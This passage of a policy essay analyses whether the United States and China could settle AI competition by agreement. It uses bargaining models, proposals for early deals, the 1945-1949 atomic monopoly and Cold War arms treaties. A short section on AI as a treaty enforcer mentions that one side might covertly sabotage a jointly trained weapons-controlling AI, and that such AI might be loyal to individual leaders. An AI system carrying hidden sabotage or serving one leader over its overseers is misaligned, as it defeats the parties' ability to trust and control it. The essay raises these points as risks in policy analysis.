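Patell and Guest suggested that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a deposit of money, which the United States would eventually get back, the chips could stay abroad indefinitely while it kept using them. A dominant United States might take them back by force, though it would have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time. The arrangement would also depend on the host being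 willing to act against the most powerful country in the world.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties, which prevent a powerful country from blocking enforcement after a breach. If a party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But the sanctions targeted a much weaker state. No group of countries now has comparable leverage over the United States, and other countries would have less if the American lead in AI became overwhelming.

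### AI as an enforcer

The online essay *Freeing Thucydides* speculates that AI itself could be the missing guarantor. An AI system that controlled weapons might follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can promise. Two countries could train such a system together, inspect its weights, or hold the weights in joint custody, so that neither could change the rules alone.

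The essay's argument does not depend on leaders trusting AI from the start. By the time a deal was possible, governments might already rely on AI to run their armed forces and economies, and those systems could negotiate and explain the terms. The deal would only have to be better than a preventive war or a decisive defeat. Small agreements might come first and quickly lead to larger ones.

The author admits that a country might forbid its AI systems from bargaining, or that one side might sabotage the jointly trained system in ways the other could not detect. A settlement could also lock in bad aims, especially if the AI systems were loyal to individual leaders. Patell and Guest's concerns also apply, because developers still cannot make AI models reliably refuse requests.

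One reader objected that the essay ignores an obvious alternative, in which rising stakes could make the risk of losing intolerable to each side and lead to war before any settlement is possible. The reader wanted an argument that AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the danger of one side taking everything, which the essay does not provide. It accepts that rapid change makes commitment problems worse, but relies on higher stakes also giving everyone more reason to negotiate.

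The two countries would have to build the enforcer while they were still roughly able to hold each other to account. If the leader built it alone, the follower would have no more reason to trust the system than to trust the leader. The essay also predicts that any settlement would reflect the balance of power at the time, so a country that expected to pull further ahead would still want to postpone the talks.

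## Whether agreement is easier before anyone knows who will lead

A country that expects to pull ahead has reason to delay an agreement, and one that has already won has little reason to share. Two rivals might do better to settle while neither knows who will win. Some economists and political scientists have long argued that people agree on rules most readily when they cannot tell whom the rules will favour. If that is true of AI, a clear American lead could make agreement harder, because the United States would no longer need protection against losing.

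### The veil of uncertainty

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made this argument about constitutions in the 1980s. In their example, a dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the support price for milk because he can see what he would lose. But he might accept a general rule against political interference in all prices, because he cannot easily tell whether he would gain or lose. The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the less people know how it will affect them, and the more they care about avoiding a disaster that might fall on anyone.

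According to the economics website Econlib, Buchanan's standard example was accident law. Hardly anyone knows whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly everyone could accept the same rule about who pays. The philosopher John Rawls had asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own place in society. Buchanan thought people's real uncertainty about their future made this pretense unnecessary.

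The political scientist Oran Young brought the idea to international regimes, the rules and institutions through which states manage a shared problem such as pollution. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why states form regimes for some problems but not for others that look much the same. His *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) describes a "veil of uncertainty", created by anything that makes it hard to predict how an institution will affect one's interests over time.

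Negotiators may often know roughly where they stand when they write the rules. The blog post *Magna Carta Club* argues that most constitutional rules lock in existing political advantages, with the US Constitution as an example. Washington and Beijing also know a good deal about their positions, since public estimates put American models about half a year ahead. They know much less about what that lead will be worth in ten years, which matters more for a long agreement.

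### Shared uncertainty and disagreement

Two governments can be very uncertain about who will win and still agree about their relative strength, so this argument need not contradict Blainey's view that peace depends on an agreed measurement of power. If Washington and Beijing each put their own chance of winning at 50 percent, their estimates match, whereas if each puts its own chance at 80 percent, both are more confident but they disagree. Matching estimates of 50 percent meet Blainey's condition for peace, although he thought governments would find it easier to agree when one was much stronger.

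He had a point, because two governments that know little may still choose different probabilities. In Friedman's survey, two groups of officials judged opposite statements, and their probabilities added up to 110 percent, even though the groups had no reason to favour different answers. Two sides that share the same uncertainty can therefore come to disagree without either learning anything.

Secrets can have the same effect. A government whose laboratories had made an unannounced breakthrough would refuse an even division, while one whose laboratories had run into trouble would be eager for it. A rival might therefore take an offer to share as a sign of weakness and demand more, so each government has reason to let the other propose a deal first.

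### Insurance against losing

If governments care only about the average share they can expect, a deal between two that agree on each side's odds of winning spares them just the damage and expense of fighting or racing. If they also dislike risking their country's future, a deal is worth more because it protects each of them against losing everything.

Suppose two governments have even odds of winning an AI race, the winner gets everything and the loser nothing, and each government values a share at its square root. Racing is then worth 0.5 to each government, the same as a certain share of a quarter, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. Each therefore prefers any certain share above a quarter to racing, and both would accept any split that gives each at least a quarter. This holds even if racing uses no resources and does no damage.

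Now suppose both know that the United States has won, and that fighting to enforce its victory would reduce its payoff by 0.1. The United States will then accept no less than 0.9. A deal is still possible, but it would give China at most 0.1, compared with at least 0.25 before the result.

If governments value a share at its square root, the smallest share each will accept is the square of its estimated chance of winning. The table shows how much is left to bargain over for several pairs of estimates, again assuming the race costs nothing.

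| American estimate of US chance | Chinese estimate of China's chance | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | almost 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | none |

In the first three rows, the gains from a deal shrink as the lead grows, even if both sides recognise the lead. The two governments in the fourth row have the same conflicting estimates as Strongland and Weakville in Delaney's story. Those estimates ruled out a deal in the story, where each side counted only its expected share and stood to lose 0.1 by fighting. They allow a deal here because both governments would give up something to avoid the risk of losing. A deal is impossible only in the last row, where both governments are very confident.

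The result depends heavily on assuming that the loser gets nothing. China would still have its nuclear weapons if it lost an AI race. If that let the loser keep a quarter of the stakes, an even race would be worth about 0.47 of the stakes to each government, and both would accept only splits that gave each side between 0.47 and 0.53. A government that doubts AI will decide so much has less reason to insure itself through an agreement.

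Leaders might also prefer to gamble. Suppose dominance matters so much to them that they value a share at its square instead of its square root, so half of the stakes is worth only a quarter as much as all of them. Each would then want at least 0.71 of the stakes to give up an even chance of winning everything, and no deal would be possible. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests he sees the stakes as all or nothing, but it doesn't show whether he would give up part of them to avoid the risk of losing.

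### Proposals to settle AI terms early

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse applied this reasoning to AI, suggesting that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won the race to superintelligence. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, but once it has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

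MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the same about power within a country. Almost all Americans might now support rules that stop a small group from using AI to take over the government, but people who came close to having that power would resist them. They also wanted governments to agree on rules for space resources before anyone can claim them. They wrote that states were likely to make major new space agreements by around 2027, and that the last significant one had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

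They thought the leading country could use a large lead to slow down during the most dangerous period. Its rivals might agree to let it keep the lead if it credibly promised to share power and benefits later. A lead and an early settlement could therefore support each other, as long as the leader promised to share before it had won.

In a later paper on the US-China deal with fixed shares of future resources, Forethought tried to measure what would be lost by waiting. In its example, the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1, and both governments value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of racing, and an equal division would give each 5,000. After each side gets that minimum, 98 percent of the total is left to bargain over. The share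 left falls to 60 percent if one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and to 9 percent at 99 percent. Both would accept an equal division unless one side's chance of winning were above about 92 percent.

These numbers assume an extreme dislike of risk. At even odds, each government would trade its half-chance at the entire future for 1 percent of it. If each government instead valued a share of the future by the square root of its size, it would want 25 percent, and one side would reject an equal division once its chance of winning passed about 71 percent. Economists can learn about people's attitudes to risk from the insurance they buy, but there is no comparable evidence of how much of the future a head of government would give up for safety.

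The argument for settling early does not need such extreme values. If two governments share all their information, today's odds already reflect what they expect to learn, so next year's odds will on average be the same, though they could move in either direction. Suppose each side has an even chance today, and that in a year one will have an 80 percent chance, but neither knows which. With square-root values, the amount left to bargain over will fall from 0.50 to 0.32 whichever side pulls ahead. Forethought showed that, under its own assumptions, waiting shrinks the expected gains from agreement whatever the starting odds, so even a country that is behind should prefer an early deal. The stronger side has more reason to hold out, but the weaker one can offer it a larger share to sign now.

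This conclusion fails if each government expects the odds to move in its own favor, because each may then prefer to wait. For example, Chinese officials might expect to catch up while American officials expect their lead to grow. Both would be uncertain about the future, but they would disagree about which outcome is more likely.

An early deal could also be a mistake that nobody can correct. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Governments might likewise sign away resources whose value they do not yet understand. Forethought suggests limiting an agreement to certain kinds of resources, or to those likely to matter within 20 years. Its claim that voluntary deals hurt nobody else is harder to accept when two countries divide the world's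 future resources, because other countries have no say.

### Whether the winner would keep an early deal

Suppose the two governments agree on equal shares while the odds are even, and the United States later becomes sure of winning. It could break the agreement, lose 0.1 by fighting, and end up with 0.9 instead of 0.5. If it had instead waited until it was sure of winning and settled for 0.9, it would gain nothing by breaking the agreement. The early agreement protects the loser better but gives the winner a much stronger reason to break it.

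Forethought accepts that sanctions or damage to its reputation would not deter a country on the verge of a decisive advantage. As one remedy, it suggests that the two countries grow in proportion, each keeping enough strength to punish small violations, so that neither gains a decisive advantage. Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed that major powers develop frontier AI jointly. Both proposals aim to keep any country from winning the race, and they would be easier to start while the countries were close, since a country far ahead would have to give up most of its lead.

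Treaty practice gives some evidence that governments think in terms of insurance. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) argued that states may refuse to sign an agreement if they expect later events to change how much they gain from it. An expiry date limits that risk. The paper's tests on a random sample of treaties supported the prediction that states use expiry dates more when they face more uncertainty and dislike risk more. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos reported that the typical agreement in a random sample had a limited duration, as did more than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

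An expiry date protects a government from being stuck with a bad agreement, but it conflicts with the protection against losing the race that Forethought's deal provides. In a model from *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states learn over time who gains more from an agreement and then renegotiate it. If the United States and China renegotiated their equal shares after the race had a clear winner, the winner could demand a 0.9 share, and the loser would no longer be protected. Forethought also warns that both countries might race to be in a stronger position when the agreement expired.

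A review date can still help get an agreement signed. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. That worked in Antarctica, where no country was about to become dominant. AI might change too much in 30 years, or even three, for a review date to reassure a country that was falling behind.

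An agreement that is harder to leave would better protect whichever country ends up weaker. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to become more powerful gives something up by accepting such terms. Two countries that did not know which of them would become stronger might both accept penalties for leaving, but the United States would have less reason to do so if it were confident that its lead would grow.

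### Whether uncertainty makes governments cautious

Uncertainty has not always made bargaining easier. From the 1970s, coastal states took control of fishing up to 200 nautical miles from their shores and had to decide who could catch how much. *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* attributes much of these zones' poor record to domestic disputes over the division of benefits, and argues that uncertainty in the early years made the disputes worse. In all three of its cases, Iceland, Norway and Atlantic Canada, a government could enforce a settlement, but no authority can enforce one between the United States and China.

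The rules for mining the deep seabed are a closer parallel, because states negotiated them before the industry existed. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that an earlier study of the mining regime's finances considered how states differed in their probability estimates, risk aversion and patience. Such differences can make a deal possible, since a state that worries more about a bad outcome can pay another to bear some of the risk. Even with this uncertainty, the United States refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982, mainly because of its seabed mining rules.

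Even odds could also make a race more intense. In a standard economic model of a contest, each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the combined effort. If the two sides are equally efficient, each spends effort worth a quarter of the prize. If one is four times as efficient, it wins 80 percent of the time and each spends effort worth 16 percent of the prize, because the weaker side has less to gain by trying harder and the stronger side can win with less effort. Shared uncertainty would therefore make an agreement not to race more valuable, since it would save the two sides effort worth half the prize in total. But if they failed to agree, they would waste more than in a race with an obvious leader.

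Uncertainty about who will lead should, however, make a preventive attack less likely, as the two-round example showed. Fear of losing may still push governments to race harder, even if it does not push them to war. Trump's refusal to slow down despite the American lead fits that pattern. An American president might well fear losing if he doubted that China would keep its side of an early deal.

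## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had shown that they worked by dropping two on Japan. Yet Washington and Moscow reached no agreement on atomic weapons in those four years, and their quarrel over Europe grew worse. This history is a problem for the view that a clear lead makes a settlement easier.

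### The London meeting, September 1945

American leaders disagreed about how to use their advantage. According to the Department of Energy, Secretary of War Henry Stimson thought the Soviet Union would begin "a secret armament race" unless the United States offered it full partnership in atomic energy. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected the bomb to strengthen his position in negotiations.

The American atomic monopoly may have made agreement easier for a few weeks. Gill, in *Cold War Origins*, reviews the historian Gar Alperovitz's argument that American diplomats became firmer after Hiroshima and the Soviet government briefly became more willing to yield. This willingness ended in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London to discuss peace treaties with the countries that had fought on Germany's side. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state,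 and his British colleague refused to discuss treaties for Romania and Bulgaria until those countries broadened their pro-Soviet governments. At a reception, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and Byrnes joked that he would pull it out if Molotov did not stop stalling.

Molotov took his orders from Stalin by cable. Pechatnov (*The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, 1999) quotes Stalin telling Molotov to concede nothing on Romania and to show "absolute adamancy" even if the Americans offered concessions. Stalin added that if the conference failed, the failure would be Byrnes's. The conference broke up in early October without a final communiqué.

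Pechatnov thinks Stalin saw toughness as the best way to reduce the bomb's diplomatic value. The London cables he quotes are about Romania, Italy's colonies and the control of Japan, so the link with the bomb is his inference, and Stalin might have been just as stubborn if the Americans had not had the bomb. But the reasoning makes sense, because giving way would have shown the Americans that the bomb gave them leverage and given them reason to use that leverage again. A weaker country may therefore become more stubborn as its weakness becomes more obvious.

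### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counter-proposal

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of 12 countries. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic work worldwide, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

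Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, within three months according to an American chronology archived by the advocacy group ICAAD. Moscow also insisted on keeping its Security Council veto over any control system.

Each plan required the other side to take the risk first. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Both plans therefore had a commitment problem, because one government would have had to trust the other to do its part later.

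The Soviet position on inspection shifted during the autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces the change through Stalin's files. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet case was weak because Moscow seemed to oppose all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But these would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway concludes that Stalin wanted a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan so as to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly, and that he may have thought an agreement neither possible nor desirable.

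Baruch was no more flexible. According to Time's *The Inflexibles*, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were openly annoyed by his refusal to compromise on the veto, and only Australia and Brazil supported his demand for an immediate showdown.

On 30 December the commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946) lists Gromyko's objections that the control system stood outside the Security Council, that the limits on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

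The voting also helps explain why Moscow cared so much about the veto, since Soviet diplomats had just seen the majority the United States could rely on. A paper presented to New Zealand's parliament in 1949, now in the National Library of New Zealand, summarises the Soviet charge that this majority would make the proposed agency a trust "dominated by the United States".

### What Soviet leaders said about the bomb

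In September 1946 the journalist Alexander Werth asked Stalin whether the American atomic monopoly threatened peace. In the State Department's text, Stalin replied that atomic bombs were meant to "frighten the weak-nerved" and could not decide a war. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's translation of the same reply, he conceded that the monopoly "creates a threat" and added that it could not last long and that the world would prohibit the weapon's use.

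A month later Hugh Baillie, president of the United Press news agency, asked whether the Soviet Union had a bomb, and Stalin answered no (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1946). In November 1947 Molotov hinted at the opposite, declaring that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to exist. Time's *To Shake in Our Shoes* pointed out that American scientists had been saying much the same for two years. The basic science was public, but Russia might still lack the technology to produce a bomb.

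Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, when his country was in ruins and short of almost everything. He would hardly have done that if he thought the weapon unimportant, so his claim that the bomb was not a serious force was largely bluff. Molotov's hint in 1947 was also bluff, since the first Soviet test was almost two years away.

But Stalin probably believed part of what he told Werth. He said atomic bombs were "utterly insufficient" to decide a war, which was a reasonable military judgement given how few the Americans had in 1946. He could think, without contradiction, that a few bombs would not defeat the Soviet army and that a country without any would eventually be in serious trouble.

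### The size and secrecy of the American stockpile

The United States had very few bombs at first. The table gives two series of figures, one from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and one from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The forecasts come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

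| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner | CIA forecast of the first Soviet bomb, made that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | none |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | January 1950 at the earliest (June); probably not before 1953 (December) |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest |

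The two series differ by a factor of more than two for 1947 and 1948, even though both were compiled decades later. At the time, the size of the stockpile was among the most closely guarded American secrets. In a 1949 speech published in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The government did not release figures covering 1949 until 1993 (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013).

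Norris notes that the first delivery system was a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb. Soviet fighters could shoot these bombers down, and thirteen bombs would have done terrible damage to a few cities without stopping the Soviet army from advancing in Europe.

The size of that army was also disputed. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1946) reports that Winston Churchill said the Soviet Union had 200 divisions on a war footing in occupied Europe, while Stalin admitted to 60 and said he would soon cut them to 40. A commentator quoted by UPI (1946) said a division could have anything from 5,000 to 35,000 men, so Stalin's 60 could have meant anywhere from 300,000 to 2.1 million soldiers.

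The monopoly therefore gave the United States a clear lead over the Soviet Union in one weapon, but not necessarily in overall strength. To compare the two countries as a whole, an official would have had to weigh a secret number of bombs against an uncertain number of soldiers, with only the attacks on Japan as a guide to what atomic bombs could do.

### What each side knew about the other's project

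Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test, writes that this espionage saved Soviet scientists a year or two. One of the spies was the physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom the British arrested early in 1950. It is less certain how well Moscow could count American bombs, since a spy who supplies a design does not necessarily know how many bombs have been built.

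Americans knew much less about the Soviet project. Analysts at the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates assumed that it would follow the American timetable and that a uranium shortage would hold it back. The United States controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Washington and its allies bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment.

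Evidence against the forecast arrived in December 1946, when a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Shipping documents later showed calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures.

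The analysts saw that so much calcium implied a large programme, but they trusted their estimate that the Soviet Union had too little uranium for one. That estimate came from prewar geological surveys and missed the deposits that Soviet miners were already working in the Urals. As the analysts refined their forecast, they moved the likely date later.

They did have some reason to think the Soviet project was in trouble. The CIA estimate of July 1948, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, records that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, almost four years after the Soviets actually tested one.

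### The Berlin blockade and the Soviet test

In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. The United States and Britain supplied those sectors by air for almost a year. In July 1948 President Truman sent B-29s to Britain. The B-29 was the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones he sent lacked the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb.

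Stalin began the Berlin blockade, the most dangerous confrontation of the period, when the United States had a few dozen atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. He evidently did not believe that the monopoly let Washington dictate terms in Germany. But his forces did not shoot down the planes supplying the city, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having forced the western powers out. The monopoly may have helped prevent war, but it did not produce a wider settlement. The two sides agreed only to reopen the routes to Berlin and hold another foreign ministers' meeting, and Germany remained divided.

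The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles, and on 23 September Truman announced that an atomic explosion had taken place in the Soviet Union. The CIA had repeated its forecast of a first Soviet bomb in mid-1953 five days before the test, and its analysts repeated it again three days before Truman's announcement.

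According to Burr, Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would have no reason to speed up their own programme. When Truman exposed the test, they did not admit to it and tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947. They had hinted at a bomb before they had one, but such vague boasts carried little risk. News of the real test soon prompted the Americans to build faster. In April 1950 officials in Washington drew up NSC 68, which called for massive military spending. Burr also thinks the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South that June.

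### Why no settlement followed

One explanation is that the two governments disagreed about how much power the bomb gave the United States. Stalin's public remarks, his behaviour over Berlin and the small American stockpile support this. The Soviet crash programme counts against it, because it shows that he took the bomb seriously as a long-term source of power. The disagreement may have been mostly about how much power the bomb gave at the time. Byrnes behaved in London as if a handful of bombs should bring concessions on Romania, and Stalin behaved as if they should not.

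Soviet leaders also expected the monopoly to end soon. Stalin told Werth so, and his spies and scientists gave him stronger grounds for expecting this than any American analyst had for doubting it. An Irish diplomat's report from late 1945, in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, cites an informant who said the Russians expected to solve the remaining problems within months. That was far too optimistic, but it suggests that some people in Moscow expected from the beginning that the monopoly would be brief.

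Different expectations about how long the monopoly would last could block a deal. Suppose the United States could expect 0.8 of whatever was in dispute in each year of the monopoly and 0.5 in each year after it, and both governments looked ten years ahead from 1945. If the United States expected the monopoly to last until 1953, it would put its average share at 0.74. If the Soviet Union expected the monopoly to end in 1949, it would put the average American share at 0.62. If each side lost 0.05 by having no agreement, the United States would want at least 0.69 and the Soviet Union would concede at most 0.67, so they could not settle.

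The example depends on each side expecting to lose little from an arms race. If each expected to lose 0.1, the Americans would accept as little as 0.64 and the Soviet Union would concede up to 0.72, leaving room for a deal under the same forecasts. The disagreement over dates therefore mattered mainly because neither government yet saw the race itself as a great danger.

Distrust is also well documented. In London, Byrnes proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years. Molotov wanted to pursue it because it addressed the Soviet fear of another German invasion. Stalin told him it was a manoeuvre to divert attention from Japan, give the United States an equal role in Europe and weaken Soviet alliances. Stalin was therefore unlikely to believe that the Americans would give up their bombs after he let inspectors into the Soviet Union. The Americans did not trust any inspection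 that Moscow could veto.

It is harder to tell whether better guarantees would have helped, because Stalin may have had aims that no terms could meet. Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying some forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko negotiated for the Soviet side, so he was well placed to know, but decades of arms racing may have made the outcome look inevitable to him. Stalin's cables from 1945 are better evidence of his aims in Europe. He told Molotov not to fear a breakdown of the talks if success required a concession on Romania.

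Stalin accepted some bargains. Late in 1945 he agreed to Truman's proposal that both countries withdraw their troops from Czechoslovakia at the same time. The withdrawal required only brief trust, and neither side gave up anything it considered vital. No American offer showed whether he would accept a bargain on atomic weapons, because every version of the Baruch Plan required him to abandon his project while the United States still had its bombs.

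Stalin's determination to have his own bomb and his expectation of getting it soon are the best supported of these explanations, and they reinforced each other. Knowing the exact number of American bombs each year would have given him more reason to hurry but no more reason to settle. Until 1948 the figures were so low that they might even have reassured him. The case does not refute Blainey's thesis, since he could reply that the two governments never agreed on their relative strength. But it does count against the belief that an obvious technological lead is enough to make governments agree on who is stronger.

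### What carries over to AI

McGuire argues that a deal requires China to conclude it cannot catch up. Soviet leaders never reached that conclusion, although they started with no bomb, poor uranium ore and a ruined economy. China's public models are only about half a year behind American ones, and its companies can use and copy American products. A lead of several months seems unlikely to persuade Beijing to give up when a complete monopoly did not persuade Moscow.

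The comparison has a weakness that favours McGuire. The atomic bomb was a threshold: a country that built one could soon threaten its rival's cities, even with a smaller arsenal. The Soviet Union could therefore expect the worst of its weakness to end at a definite point. No one has identified a similar threshold in AI. A country that stayed eight months behind year after year might eventually lose hope, which Stalin had no reason to do.

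China already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked until 1949. China's leaders therefore have less to fear from an American lead in AI than Stalin had from the bomb, and are under less pressure either to make concessions or to strike first. The attacks on Japan also showed what the bomb could do, whereas nothing comparable has shown how much a lead in AI would help in a war.

The CIA's mistake over Bitterfeld could easily recur. Analysts who estimate China's AI capabilities from its supply of advanced chips are reasoning much as earlier analysts did when they estimated Soviet progress on the bomb from the supply of uranium ore. They could miss China's use of chips abroad or better training methods, as their predecessors missed the uranium deposits in the Urals. Evidence that does not fit the estimate, such as an unexpectedly good model, deserves more weight than analysts gave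 the Bitterfeld calcium.

An American proposal that asked China to open its laboratories first, in return for limits on American companies later, would face the objection Gromyko raised in 1946. So would an inspection agency in which the United States and its friends had a reliable majority. The order of steps is easier to change than either country's ambitions. Both governments could accept small limits at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they withdrew their troops from Czechoslovakia, though compliance would be harder to check than a troop withdrawal.

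Nobody knows whether Stimson's approach would have worked better. He wanted to offer the Soviets partnership before the arms race began, but Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb by the time the foreign ministers met in London. It is also too late to do this with AI, because the United States and China are already racing.

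## Arms-control agreements between equals and unequals

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first nuclear arms-control treaty in 1963 and kept negotiating new ones until the Soviet Union collapsed. Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department before he moved to AI policy, and he bases his advice about China on that record.

A September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations claimed that countries reach bilateral agreements on strategic arms only when they are already at overall parity, or when one of them has decided that it cannot win and would do better to lock in a disadvantage. The article reported no known case in which such an agreement between unequal countries made the leader lose its overall advantage, or restrained the trailing country before it had concluded that the race was lost.

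By this rule AI is not ready for a treaty, so McGuire wants Washington to end China's hope of overtaking the United States before negotiating limits. Parity would satisfy the rule just as well. In May, McGuire considered the option of loosening export controls so that China could catch up, but rejected it as a gamble on Chinese goodwill. He also rejected waiting for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing into cooperating. He rejected both because of his judgements about China and risk. The treaties give no reason to prefer a race that one side has conceded over parity, and most of his examples involve parity.

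### The Cold War treaties

The table gives the main terms of six treaties and the balance between the two countries when they signed. The warhead figures are later estimates.

| Treaty | Main terms | Balance at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | no nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | about 28,000 American warheads and 4,000 Soviet ones |
| SALT I, 1972 | five-year freeze on missile launchers: about 1,600 Soviet and 1,054 American on land, at most 950 and 710 on submarines | more Soviet launchers, about twice as many American strategic warheads |
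| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | two missile-defence sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site | better American technology, more Soviet deployment |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missiles and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | rough nuclear parity |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | no ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | large Soviet lead in these missiles, rough parity in longer-range ones |
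| START, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each, under agreed counting rules | rough nuclear parity, failing Soviet economy |

The test ban fits McGuire's rule badly. The United States had about seven times as many warheads, and the Soviet Union had not given up competing, since it went on to build an arsenal of about 40,000. McGuire points out that the limits were identical and that both countries had already tested a great deal. But two very unequal countries can accept identical limits, especially when the limits restrict them little, and both countries continued testing underground.

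A ban on all nuclear tests would have restrained Washington and Moscow more. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reduces their disagreement in early 1963 to the number of on-site inspections per year. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. The two governments avoided having to settle this by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

McGuire's May article explains the test ban differently. He wrote that nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war. Within about nine months they had signed the test ban and an agreement to set up a hotline. If he is right, fear of war produced the agreements while the balance of strength stayed much the same. In the bargaining formula, this means that having no deal became worse.

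The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) support McGuire more strongly. In January 1964, President Johnson proposed a freeze on US and Soviet strategic missiles and bombers. The United States was far ahead, and Moscow refused. Moscow accepted a freeze on launchers in 1972, after it had overtaken the United States in their number, though the two proposals differed in detail.

The ABM Treaty qualifies the claim about leaders. The United States had better missile-defence technology and still accepted equal limits. McGuire explains that Washington expected the Soviet Union to overwhelm any defence by building more missiles, which were comparatively cheap. A leader may therefore give up a technical lead if it thinks the lead is worth little. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Chinese officials who doubt that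 a stronger America would keep its promises could cite that withdrawal.

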